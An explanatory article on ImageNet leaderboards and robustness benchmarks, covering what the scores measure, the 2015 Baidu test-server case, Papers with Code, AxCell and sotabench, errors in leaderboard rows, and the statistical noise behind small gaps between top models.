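# ImageNet leaderboards and the comparison of robustness results across papers

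## ImageNet accuracy and the kinds of robustness

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. An ImageNet leaderboard is a public list of published scores on one test of these classifiers, sorted from best to worst. The best-known leaderboards were on Papers with Code, a website that closed in 2025. Some ranked models by plain accuracy, and others by robustness, meaning how well a classifier performs on damaged, unusual or deliberately altered images. The leaderboards are kept in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, and a successor site, Papers With Code 2, has put them back online.

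One of these tables covers ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and compression. The top entry in Papers With Code 2's *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* is "DINOv2 (ViT-g/14, frozen model, linear eval)", with a score of 28.2. Its row is marked "Yes" for extra data, dated April 2023, and linked to a paper and its code. The next entry is "CAFormer-B36 (IN21K, 384)", which scored 30.8, also with extra data, and is dated October 2022. The score measures error, so lower is better and DINOv2 leads by 2.6 points. To interpret that lead, a reader would need to know what "frozen", "linear eval", "IN21K" and "384" mean, how large the two models are, which images each had already seen, and whether both were tested in the same way. The rows give some of this information in shorthand, but the rest is only in the papers.

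### The images and the score

The full ImageNet has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, and papers call it ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k. Most published scores come from a smaller set, ImageNet-1k, assembled by the organisers of an annual competition. Since 2012 it has had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Some classes are narrow, such as the 120 breeds of dog. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows several things.

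A model learns from the training images, and its developers use the validation images to choose between versions of it. The organisers used the test images to determine final scores. They published these images without labels, and entrants sent their predictions to an evaluation server.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess is the labelled class. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the model's five best guesses. The competition scored entries on top-5 error, which makes sense when every image has a single label, because a classifier that answers "desk" for a photograph labelled "laptop" may be right that the photograph shows a desk. The two accuracies can differ widely. The best ImageNet model tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy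 of 96%.

Papers nearly always report accuracy on the validation images rather than the test images, because the validation labels are public and anyone can compute the score without a server. This is so common that Recht and colleagues use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet. But developers then pick the best version of a model using the same images that produce its published score. In *DINOv2*, the source of the first row, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) tried 52 combinations of classifier settings and reported the highest validation accuracy, "as is common practice". Picking the maximum raises the score somewhat, and measuring by how much requires fresh test images.

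### From pixels to a prediction

A neural network classifier takes in a grid of pixels, often 224 by 224, and puts out 1,000 numbers, one for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest number. It computes these numbers through a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights, also called parameters. In the usual training procedure, the weights start out random. The training program feeds in a batch of images, converts the outputs into probabilities and computes a loss, typically −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. It then calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts them all slightly to lower it.

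An epoch is one pass through the training images. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022), the source of the second row, describes runs of 300 epochs. Developers also crop, flip, distort and blend the training images so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. The training recipe consists of these alterations, the image size, the length of training and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights).

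The tables include two main families of architecture, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, so their early layers respond only to small neighbourhoods of pixels. ResNet (2015) is the standard convolutional baseline, and ConvNeXt (2022) is a modernised design. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and use an operation called attention to pass information between them. The original, ViT, applies attention across the whole image, while Swin mostly confines it to local windows. "ViT-g/14" in the first row means a very large ViT ("g" for giant) with patches 14 pixels wide. CAFormer is a hybrid, with convolutions in its first two stages and attention in its last two.

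Training on ImageNet-1k can start from a pretrained network instead of random weights. Developers first train the network on other images, usually many more of them, and then adapt it to the 1,000 classes. The CAFormer-B36 in the second row was pretrained for 90 epochs on the labelled images of ImageNet-21k, hence "IN21K". DINOv2's pretraining was self-supervised, so it needed no labels. The network receives crops of a photograph and learns to match the output that a slowly changing copy of itself gives for another crop of the same photograph. Oquab and colleagues ran this pretraining on 142 million images, which included all of ImageNet-22k. They found most of the rest by searching 1.2 billion web pictures for ones that resembled images in curated datasets.

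A pretrained network can then produce ImageNet answers in several ways. In full fine-tuning, training continues on ImageNet-1k and every weight may change. CAFormer-B36 went through 30 such epochs with images 384 pixels wide, which is where the "384" comes from. With a linear classifier on frozen features, the pretrained weights stay fixed. The network turns each image into a list of numbers (its features), and developers train only a final layer that maps those numbers to the 1,000 classes. In the simplest version of DINOv2's set-up, that layer has about 1.5 million weights, on top of 1.1 billion frozen ones.

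A zero-shot classifier, such as one built from OpenAI's CLIP, needs no training on ImageNet-1k labels. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions to place an image close to its description in a shared numerical space. The tester writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model predicts the class whose phrase is closest to the image.

Accuracy depends on whether a model is frozen and given a linear classifier or fine-tuned. The largest DINOv2 model reached 86.5% top-1 accuracy at 224 pixels with a linear classifier, and 88.5% with fine-tuning. The effect can be much larger on corrupted images. MAE, a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches of ImageNet-1k photographs, ranks sixth in the ImageNet-C table at 33.8 after full fine-tuning. Oquab and colleagues froze an MAE model of the same size class, added a linear classifier and measured 61.4,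 which would rank 37th. MAE is an extreme case because its features are weak without fine-tuning, and the two tests may have differed in other details. Still, DINOv2's 28.2 comes from a frozen model, while most published robustness results, as its developers point out, come from models fine-tuned end to end.

### Three meanings of robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered validation images. "Robustness" can refer to any of three other properties, and a single photograph of a goldfish can illustrate the differences between them.

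Corruption robustness is accuracy on images that have been degraded, for example by motion blur. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, at five strengths each, to the 50,000 validation images. The usual summary is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. A score of 28.2 means that the model's error rate is, on average across the corruption types, 28.2% of AlexNet's, not that the model gets 28.2% of the images wrong.

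Robustness to distribution shift is how well a model classifies new images that differ in kind from most of its training data, such as an embroidered goldfish shown to a model trained mainly on photographs. ImageNet-R is a collection of such renditions. In Papers With Code 2's *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-R*, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of them, and the CAFormer-B36 from the second row misclassifies 29.6%. Other test sets of this kind are ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings, and ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

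Adversarial robustness concerns changes chosen by an attacker. Someone with access to the network's weights might change each pixel of the goldfish photograph by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps, choosing the changes to raise the loss. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network may now label it "toaster". A classifier is adversarially robust on an image *x* if it gives the correct label for every *x* + *δ* in which no entry of *δ* exceeds a limit *ε* in size. This is a worst-case property, whereas the other two kinds of robustness are averages over images that nobody tailored to the model.

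A model can gain one kind of robustness and lose another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured robustness to attacks, corruptions and distribution shift, along with other properties, on 326 models. In its comparison of models trained on ImageNet-1k with counterparts trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger training set raised clean accuracy and corruption robustness in both families of architecture but lowered the adversarial robustness of the transformers. A high ranking for corruption robustness is therefore not evidence that a model resists attacks. Training on attacked images improved adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift but lowered clean accuracy.

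Papers that report "corruption robustness" may measure it on different scales. Hesse and colleagues define it as accuracy on corrupted images divided by clean accuracy, so their numbers are not directly comparable with mCE values.

### What a gap between two scores can mean

According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every group in the ImageNet competition trained on the same data, and the organisers scored everyone on the same held-out images. This made the architectures comparable. Results in a table compiled from separate papers may not share these conditions.

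Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, put the difficulty as a formula: accuracy = *f*(*A*, *T*, *N*), where *A* is the architecture, *T* the training setting and *N* the noise of measurement. For robustness tables it helps to list the data and the evaluation protocol (the rules of the test) separately:

score = *f*(architecture, recipe, data, protocol, noise)

A reader can credit the difference between two papers' scores to one factor (architecture, training recipe, data or protocol) only if the other three were the same in both papers and the difference is larger than the noise. Comparisons between papers often don't meet this condition. Wightman and colleagues found published accuracies from 75.2% to 79.5% for one unchanged architecture, ResNet-50. A new design that scores four points above the lower figure may do so entirely because of a better recipe.

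The two rows at the top of the ImageNet-C table share almost nothing except the test images:

| | DINOv2 (row 1) | CAFormer-B36 (row 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | vision transformer, 1.1 billion parameters | convolution and attention, 99 million parameters |
| Pretraining data | 142 million images, without labels | ImageNet-21k, about 14 million labelled images |
| Training on ImageNet-1k | linear classifier on frozen features | all weights |
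| Image size in the test | 224 pixels | 384 pixels |
| Clean top-1 accuracy | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| mCE (lower is better) | 28.2 | 30.8 |

The 2.6-point gap between them could come from any of these differences, or from several that partly cancel out. Size alone could explain it, because the DINOv2 model closest in size to CAFormer-B36, ViT-B/14, scores only 42.7. The kind of pretraining data may matter as much as the amount. *LAION-C*, a 2025 benchmark paper, argues that web-scale image collections already contain blur and compression artefacts, so such damage is no longer new to models trained on them.

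Comparisons within a single paper are easier to interpret. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* reports an mCE for CAFormer-B36 at 224 pixels of 42.6 without pretraining and 31.8 with it. The architecture, image size and test are the same, so the 10.8-point difference is due to the combined effect of pretraining's extra images and changed training schedule.

Such figures can't reliably be used to correct other papers' scores, because the size of an effect depends on the model. Among the pretrained models in the same paper, going from 224 to 384 pixels improves CAFormer-B36 by 1.0 point and Swin-L by 3.5 points, but makes ConvNeXt-L worse by 1.9 points.

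The test protocol can also change the rankings. In Papers With Code 2's *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*, DINOv2 has the same 28.2 but ranks third, behind two models that adapt to the corrupted images during the test and score 22 and 23. On ImageNet-A, image size alone can change which of the two original rows ranks higher. DINOv2 classifies 75.9% of those photographs correctly at 224 pixels, while CAFormer-B36 classifies 69.4% correctly at that size and 79.5% at 384.

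## From the ImageNet competition to crowd-edited result tables, 2010 to 2020

From 2010 to 2017, the organisers of the annual ImageNet challenge scored entries on images whose labels only they held. By 2020, researchers looked up ImageNet scores on a website that anyone could edit, and researchers had calculated those scores themselves.

### A competition with hidden labels

Each year teams had about four months between the release of the images and the deadline for uploading their predictions. Before the deadline, they could check their progress by running the organisers' scoring program on the validation images. The organisers then published all the results together.

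Russakovsky and colleagues describe two other ways to run such a test and explain why the organisers rejected them. Publishing the test labels and letting teams score themselves would have left "too much leeway in overfitting to the test data", meaning that teams could tune a system to those particular images. Collecting each team's software and running it on images only the organisers had seen would have given the tightest control, but the organisers considered this infeasible with up to 100,000 test images.

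The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet), 3.57% in 2015 (ResNet) and 2.25% in 2017 (SENet), according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, which puts a trained human's error at about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. They had changed 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the yearly results don't all come from the same test, and some of the early drop may reflect the change in classes.

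Between competitions, an automatic server scored predictions year-round. Each team could submit twice a week, a limit meant to stop people from tuning their systems on the test data. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that they had "never had a problem" with abuse of the server, but they found a case of it in May 2015.

### The Baidu case

In its first public notice, on May 19, ImageNet (2015) reported that one group, which it did not name, had got around the limit of two submissions a week by creating several accounts. The organisers' second statement, on June 2, identified the group as a team from the Chinese internet company Baidu. ImageNet (2015) counted at least 30 accounts and at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, a period in which the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days in March.

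The organisers gave two reasons why extra submissions helped the team even though it never saw the test labels. A team that submits many nearly identical systems can report whichever one scores best, which gives it "a small but potentially significant advantage". It can also learn from the scores which methods work on the test images and focus its further research on those.

For a rough estimate of the first advantage, suppose 200 systems all have a true error rate of 5%, and their scores on 100,000 images differ only by chance. The standard error is then about 0.07 percentage points, and the luckiest of the 200 would have a measured error rate about 0.2 points below its true one. This is an upper estimate, because versions of one system make mostly the same mistakes and so their scores vary less. The advantage from steering research by the test scores is harder to calculate and could be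 larger.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to use the server or enter the competition for 12 months. The team apologised for a "mistake" and added a note to its paper, *Deep Image*. Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu. In a letter to AIwire (2015), Wu argued that no official rule limited the number of submissions, although the upload page carried the notice limiting them to two per week. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) quoted Matthew Zeiler, head of the AI company Clarifai, as saying that the case showed why the competition kept its test set on a separate server with limited access.

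### Scores without a referee

The organisers could catch Baidu because their server recorded every attempt. No such record exists for the validation set, where a team can test 200 versions of a model and publish the best score without breaking any rule. DINOv2's developers chose among their classifier settings in much the same way.

Chance also affects scores more on the validation set, which has half as many images as the test set. Papers usually report top-1 accuracy, which varies more by chance than top-5 because it is further from 100%. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.18 points. Under the same assumptions as before, the luckiest of 200 equally good models would gain up to half a point.

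Moving to the validation set removed several other controls:

- Researchers compute their own scores, so a bug in their evaluation code goes straight into the published figure.
- They can decide after seeing a result whether to publish it.
- They can train on any images they like, whereas the competition had given every team the same training set.

Competition entrants had always been able to choose how to resize and crop the images, because the server received only their predictions.

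The change had a real benefit too: if researchers release their model, anyone can check its published score.

Most ordinary ImageNet scores don't come from the hidden test set, but descriptions of the benchmark still mention it. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI tests in a standard format, gives ImageNet as an example and lists a test set with "labels withheld on server". A reader could easily conclude that ordinary scores come from those images.

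### Papers with Code

Without a central referee, researchers also had to work out the best existing score themselves, and they often reached different answers. Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020) give an example from language modelling in *AxCell*. Ten papers submitted to one conference in 2018 claimed improvements over the best earlier method, but the scores they gave for that method differed by more than 50 points.

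Robert Stojnic, one of Wikipedia's early developers, and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in July 2018 through their company, Atlas ML. The site's original purpose was to link machine learning papers to their code, and it also ranked the papers' results. Facebook bought the company in December 2019. Modjeska's *Why Did Facebook Acquire Another AI Startup (Atlas ML)?* puts the price at $40 million. Anyone could contribute to the site, as on Wikipedia, and Entrepreneur First's *Atlas ML* describes the content as partly automated and partly crowd-sourced. The site had 9,327 leaderboards when it closed in 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026).

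Each result table belongs to one combination of task, dataset and metric, such as Image Classification, ImageNet and Top 1 Accuracy. Each row has a model name, a score, a paper with its date, a link to any available code, and a yes-or-no flag for extra training data that doesn't specify which data or how much. The ImageNet table also has columns for details such as parameter count, but contributors often left them empty. In a surviving copy of the table, OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet*, three of five neighbouring rows with scores near 88.8% have no parameter count.

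The format has no fields for image size, length of training or evaluation protocol. Contributors who wanted to record such details put them in the model's name, as in "MaxViT-B (512res, JFT)", where "512res" is the image size and "JFT" is a large private image collection at Google. Readers can't reliably sort or filter a table by these abbreviations.

Open editing also produced duplicate tables. The surviving tables for ImageNet include one for "Number of params" and another for "Number of Params", and top-1 accuracy appears under both "Classification" and "Image Classification". A score entered in one table may be missing from its duplicate.

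### How a score gets from a paper to a row

For example, Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le introduced the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 in 2019. A contributor working by hand would find the model's top-1 accuracy in their paper's results table, then enter the model's name, the task (Image Classification), the dataset (ImageNet), the metric (Top 1 Accuracy) and the value (84.4%).

This work is slow and error-prone. Researchers posted more than 33,000 machine learning papers to the main preprint archive in 2019 alone. Kardas and colleagues, including Stojnic and Taylor, therefore built AxCell, a program that automates most of the work.

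AxCell starts from a paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to produce the PDF. The source shows exactly where each table cell begins and ends, which software working from a PDF has to infer. AxCell extracts the tables, and a small language model uses their captions to sort them into three types. Leaderboard tables contain the paper's main results, ablation tables compare variants of its own method, and irrelevant tables contain things like training settings. Kardas and colleagues trained the model on 1,400 hand-labelled tables.

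A similar model then labels each non-numeric cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a model from another paper, or something else. The text "EfficientNet-B7" alone isn't enough to choose a label, so AxCell finds passages in the paper that mention the name and gives them to the language model. It blanks out the name in those passages because the language model could otherwise memorise well-known names instead of learning how authors write about their own work.

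AxCell now has a number, 84.4, and has to work out which leaderboard it belongs to. It looks for clue words in the number's row and column, the caption, the passages that refer to the table, the abstract and the rest of the paper. For each leaderboard *k* it combines the clues *e*₁ to *e*ₘ as if they were independent:

P(*k* | clues) ∝ P(*k*) × P(*e*₁ | *k*) × … × P(*e*ₘ | *k*)

A clue counts for more if it fits few names. "Acc", for instance, fits many accuracy metrics, so it narrows the search only a little. The formula also allows for the chance that a clue appears by accident, which depends on where in the paper it comes from. AxCell chooses from a fixed list of 3,445 leaderboards, so it can't place a result on a benchmark outside that list.

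Finally, AxCell discards results that belong to other papers' models, drops uncertain matches and keeps only the paper's best result for each leaderboard. For example, it would keep EfficientNet-B7's score and drop the lower score of a smaller EfficientNet. If a paper tests one model at two image sizes, AxCell keeps the higher score, even if the lower one was measured under the same conditions as competing papers' results.

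On the website, a human reviewer selected a cell, AxCell suggested the five most likely leaderboards and converted the value to the right format, and the reviewer chose one of the five.

### How often AxCell was right

AxCell was not accurate enough to use without a human reviewer. Kardas and colleagues tested the fully automatic version on 2,802 results that people had entered from 516 papers. It recovered 23.2% of them, or roughly 650, with the task, dataset, metric and score all correct. Of the records it produced, 37.4% were entirely correct, which implies that it produced about 1,700.

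Picking the right number seems to have been the hardest part. On a smaller set of papers about language processing, AxCell had an F1 of 61.9 out of 100 when it only had to name the task, dataset and metric. F1 combines the two kinds of accuracy above. When AxCell also had to get the reported result right, its F1 fell to 25.8, compared with 7.5 for the best earlier system.

AxCell was much better at suggesting answers for a reviewer to choose from. In one experiment, Kardas and colleagues gave it correctly labelled tables and a hand-made list of clue words. Its top five suggestions included the right answer for 85% of results in speech recognition and 97% in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image.

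Kardas and colleagues attributed most of AxCell's problems to mislabelled table cells. In speech recognition papers, AxCell often confused the paper's own model with its competitors, so it could attribute an older method's score to the new paper. In image generation papers, it had difficulty identifying the dataset. It also mixed up leaderboard and ablation tables, which can look almost the same. AxCell extracts results only from tables, so it missed those given only in a graph or in running text.

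### sotabench: running the code

Neither AxCell nor a careful reviewer can verify a paper's figure. If EfficientNet-B7's 84.4% were wrong, both would copy the error. Atlas ML tried to address this with sotabench, a free service that ran researchers' code and measured the score. The competition's organisers had thought it infeasible to run everyone's software. sotabench used public validation images, whereas the competition had used secret test images.

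According to Synced's *Sotabench* (2019), the service launched in October 2019 with eight benchmarks. ImageNet and COCO, an object detection test, were for images, and the other six covered translation, language modelling and question answering. None measured robustness, so sotabench did not check scores for corrupted or adversarial images at launch.

To use sotabench, a researcher added a short evaluation script to a public code repository. The site ran the script on its own graphics processors every time the code changed. The researcher could also give the model's name and the paper's identification number. If these matched an existing record, sotabench compared its own measurement with the paper's reported result and showed whether the model had reached it. Dynamically Typed's *Papers with Code sotabench* notes that the comparison allowed a margin of error that depended on the benchmark.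 If the site had no record of a paper's results, the researcher could type them in.

All models ran on the same hardware, so their speeds were comparable. Their accuracies were less comparable because researchers could replace the default test procedure with their own. Papers with Code's *ImageNet*, the service's documentation, sets a default that shrinks each image to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224, but its full example uses a different resizing method. Allowing such changes makes sense if the aim is to reproduce a paper's result, since the test should then follow the paper, but it meant that two models could both pass the check under different test procedures.

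Some Reddit users worried about cheating. The validation labels are public, so someone could in principle write a script that returns the right answers. Synced thought cheating would be unwise on such an open platform, where others would easily spot it.

Neither Synced nor the documentation gives the share of models that reached their papers' figures, but Synced notes that the faster ImageNet models tended to be less accurate and to reproduce less often. An overall rate would probably have overstated how often published results reproduce, because researchers who volunteer working code for a public check are not a random sample.

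In April 2020, after its sale to Facebook, Papers with Code also introduced a lighter check, a checklist for judging whether a repository contains what other people need to build on it. The NeurIPS conference made the checklist part of its code submission process that year, as Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced. A repository can satisfy such a checklist without anyone having measured its model's accuracy.

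It is unclear when sotabench stopped running models. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, one part of sotabench's code last changed in May 2023 and its evaluation library last changed in March 2024. The main tables on Papers with Code continued to list the scores that papers reported.

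## What the ImageNet accuracy table recorded, and how small its top gaps are

Before it closed, Papers with Code kept a table of models' top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. One surviving copy, on the Chinese AI site HyperAI, has 1,058 rows. In the copy on OpenCodePapers, scores run from 24% to 91.0%, and eleven models score 90% or more. Among those eleven, the gap between one model and the next in the ranking is, in most cases, fewer than 40 of the 50,000 validation images.

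### The records, 2019 to 2023

The main steps since 2019, with a few smaller ones left out, were these:

| Date of paper | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Extra correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4% | |
| November 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 1,000 |
| March 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 900 |
| June 2021 | CoAtNet | 90.88% | 340 |
| March 2022 | Model soups (BASIC-L) | 90.98% | 50 |
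| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | about 10 |
| 2023 | BASIC-L trained with Lion | 91.1% | about 50 |

Each score is listed under the date of its paper's first version, even if researchers added the score in a later revision. This appears to have happened with the 90.2% score.

Noisy Student trains a teacher network on ImageNet and uses it to label a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. A student network then learns from both sets, with distortions added to its images, and becomes the next teacher. Meta Pseudo Labels also adjusts the teacher during training, based on how well the student does on real labels. Both methods used the same network, EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million parameters, so the 1.8-point gap between them is not due to architecture.

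To make a model soup, researchers fine-tune one pretrained network many times with different settings and average the resulting weights. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than any one of the fine-tuned networks. In *CoCa*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network both to match pictures with text and to write captions. CoCa's 91.0% comes from full fine-tuning. It reached 90.6% with the image encoder frozen and only a classifier trained on top, and 86.3% zero-shot. Full fine-tuning therefore scored 0.4 points higher than the frozen encoder, a gap about 20 times CoCa's lead over the best soup.

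### Rows missing from the surviving copies

CoCa tops OpenCodePapers' surviving copy, but two of the records above are missing from it. One is CoAtNet's 90.88%, which Google's *Toward Fast and Accurate Neural Networks for Image Recognition* announced as a new state of the art. CoAtNet's record was certainly in the live table, because *The Current State of the Art in Deep Learning for Image Classification*, by Byerly, Kalganova and Ott, reviewed the top 40 rows before model soups appeared and found it first. ViT-G was second with 90.45%, a smaller CoAtNet was third with the same score, and V-MoE was fourth with 90.35%. The copy has none of these four rows, although it has weaker CoAtNet and V-MoE models.

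This matters for two other results that may once have ranked above CoCa. The first is from BASIC-L, an image-text model, which reached 91.1% after its developers switched to an optimiser called Lion. The copy has no row for this fine-tuned result, but Papers With Code 2's *Zero-Shot Transfer Image Classification on ImageNet* does list a zero-shot score of 88.3% for "BASIC (Lion)", with no paper attached. The second is from OmniVec, a network trained on images, audio, text and 3D data (Srivastava and Sharma, 2024). HyperAI's page for *OmniVec* lists scores on several other image collections, including Places365 and iNaturalist, but none on ImageNet. The copies have lost rows that Byerly and colleagues saw, so they don't show whether the final live table included either result.

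There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, last updated in May 2026, lists CoCa first with 91.00%. But it has only 22 results and puts a ViT-G/14 with 90.45% second, so it omits both model soups and the Lion result. It could also omit a newer record. Another CodeSOTA page, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, labels the benchmark saturated, with no meaningful movement in more than two years. That page dates CoCa's result to December 2025, presumably when someone added it to the site. The 91.1% from 2023 is higher than any score in these tables.

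### One column for very different results

Five rows from a single paper show how much the accuracy column mixes together. They all describe MaxViT-B, one architecture with 120 million parameters:

| Image size | Training data | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | ImageNet-1k | 84.94% |
| 384 pixels | ImageNet-1k | 86.34% |
| 512 pixels | ImageNet-1k | 86.7% |
| 512 pixels | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 88.38% |
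| 512 pixels | JFT, then ImageNet-1k | 88.82% |

More than 200 rows of the table lie between the lowest and highest of these scores. Larger images account for about 1.8 points, pretraining on ImageNet-21k adds 1.7, and using Google's private JFT collection instead adds another 0.4. The training recipe also affects accuracy. The table lists ResNet-50 at 75.3%, while a newer recipe in PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using TorchVision latest primitives* raises it to 80.9%.

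Model size is an equally poor guide to rank. SEER, with 10 billion parameters, scores 85.8%, lower than the 86.5% of TinyViT, which has 21 million. TinyViT was distilled, meaning it was trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger network, and it was tested on 512-pixel images. Two models distilled from ViT-22B, a 22-billion-parameter transformer, are listed at 89.6% and 88.6%. The name of the first identifies the larger model, but the second is listed only as "ViT-B/16", with 86 million parameters, so it looks like an ordinary small transformer that matches networks seven times its size.

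Some rows are not directly comparable with the rest because their models were trained under different conditions. PAWS, a method for learning from few labels, scores 75.5% with a ResNet-50 that was given labels for only 10% of the training images, and 66.5% with 1%. Those are good results for so few labels, but in this column they rank among ordinary small networks. TransBoost uses transduction, in which training may use the unlabelled test images to tune the network. Most other rows come from models that had no access to the test images before the test.

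At least one row links to the wrong paper. "Adlik-ViT-SG+Swin_large+Convnext_xlarge(384)" scores 88.36% and is listed under *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, the paper that introduced ConvNeXt. The name describes an ensemble, a group of networks that combine their predictions. The ConvNeXt paper covers only one of the ensemble's components and reports no such ensemble. Its best accuracy is 87.8%, which has its own row with 350 million parameters, compared with 1,827 million for the ensemble.

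Contributors also copied figures from the wrong place:

- CaiT-M-48 has 438 million parameters and 377.3 billion operations in the table, exactly the figures in the neighbouring row for NFNet-F6. Byerly and colleagues give CaiT 356 million parameters.
- A BEiT-L model with 86.3% accuracy has 86 million parameters in the table and 307 million in Byerly and colleagues' review.
- "ResNet-RS-50 (160 image res)" has 84.4% accuracy and 192 million parameters, although a standard ResNet-50 has 25 million. The contributor seems to have combined the name of the paper's smallest model with the score of its largest.

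Even a correctly copied parameter count can mislead. In *Image-Text Pre-training with Contrastive Captioners*, Google Research reported that CoCa had less than half the parameters of earlier leading models, but the table lists 2,100 million for CoCa and 1,843 million and 2,440 million for the two model soups. This is probably because the table counts all of CoCa, including the part that writes captions, while Google counted only the part that classifies images.

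### Wrong flags for extra data

The yes-or-no flag for extra training data should separate models trained only on ImageNet-1k from the rest. In Papers With Code 2's table of top-5 accuracy, the first three models, Florence (99.02%), Meta Pseudo Labels (98.8%) and BiT-L (98.46%), are all wrongly marked "No". Florence was trained on about 900 million pairs of images and text, and Meta Pseudo Labels used unlabelled JFT images. Byerly and colleagues understate BiT-L's extra data at 14 million images. BiT's developers trained the "L" version on JFT's 300 million images and the smaller "M" version on ImageNet-21k.

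Further down, three of the oldest networks are marked "Yes". This is wrong for VGG and OverFeat, which trained only on the competition's images, but right for AlexNet. Its listed 84.6% matches a result in the original paper from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger release of ImageNet.

In the zero-shot table, a "No" for extra data can't be right for any model, because a zero-shot classifier has to learn from something other than the ImageNet-1k training set. Yet BASIC (Lion) and LiT-22B both have "No", while CoCa has "Yes", so the site's button for hiding models with extra data would remove CoCa and leave the other two. "No" may often mean only that nobody filled in the field, which would fit the BASIC (Lion) row, since it also lacks a paper, date and code.

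Byerly and colleagues' review does this better by giving the number of extra images used for each model, which ranges from zero to 3 billion. The highest-ranked model that used no extra images, VOLO-D5, was 26th with 87.1% accuracy.

### What 50,000 images can distinguish

Even if every row were correct, chance would affect the order. Accuracy is a proportion *p* measured on *n* images, so its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 91% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, or 64 images. A 95% confidence interval around CoCa's score runs from about 90.75% to 91.25% and includes the scores of both model soups.

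CoCa's lead of 0.02 points over the BASIC-L soup equals 10 images and could be due to rounding. Yu and colleagues report CoCa's accuracy to one decimal place, so 91.0% could be anything from 90.95% to 91.05%, or 45,475 to 45,525 correct answers. The soup's 90.98% is about 45,490 correct answers, so CoCa could be anywhere from about 15 images behind to about 35 ahead.

The standard error of a single score overstates the uncertainty about a gap, because both models take the test on the same images. Pictures that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Let *b* be the number of images that only model A classifies correctly, and *c* the number that only model B does. The gap is then (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and for small gaps its standard error is about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. The fewer images the models disagree on in this way, the more precise the comparison:

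| Images that exactly one model gets right | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 8,190 (independent errors) | 0.18 points | 0.35 points |
| 1,500 | 0.08 points | 0.15 points |
| 500 | 0.04 points | 0.09 points |

The top row shows what two models with 91% accuracy would produce if their mistakes were unrelated. Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2023), cite earlier research finding that independently trained models share many more mistakes than their accuracies alone would suggest. The lower rows are therefore more realistic, although their exact numbers are only illustrative. A 10-image lead would be significant only if the two models differed on no more than about 26 of the 50,000 images. Checking this requires both models' predictions for every image, which result tables don't include.

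To compare *methods* rather than two finished networks, a researcher also has to allow for the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, so the same recipe with another seed gives a slightly different accuracy. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.1 points, a plausible figure for a ResNet-50. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.14 points from the seeds alone. Combined with the 0.08 points from the second row above, this gives a standard error of 0.16 points, which is eight times CoCa's lead over the soup. The smallest convincing gap rises to about 0.32 points.

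Repeated runs would show how large the seed effect is for the biggest models, but they take a lot of computing time. Byerly and colleagues report that one training run of the best CoAtNet took 20,100 core-days on Google's TPU chips, which equals about 55 years on one core.

Larger gaps easily pass this test. Under the same assumptions, the 0.8-point gap between Meta Pseudo Labels and CoCa is five standard errors. But sampling error only covers the variation expected from new images of exactly the same kind. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set of 10,000 images, the BASIC-L soup scores 84.63% in OpenCodePapers' *Image classification on ImageNet v2*. The drop from its ImageNet score is about 17 times the standard error of the difference.

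### When the label is wrong

A model with 91% accuracy is marked wrong on 4,500 validation images, but many of those answers are defensible. According to research summarised by Peychev and colleagues, about a fifth of ImageNet images show more than one object. Top-1 accuracy counts only one of those objects as correct.

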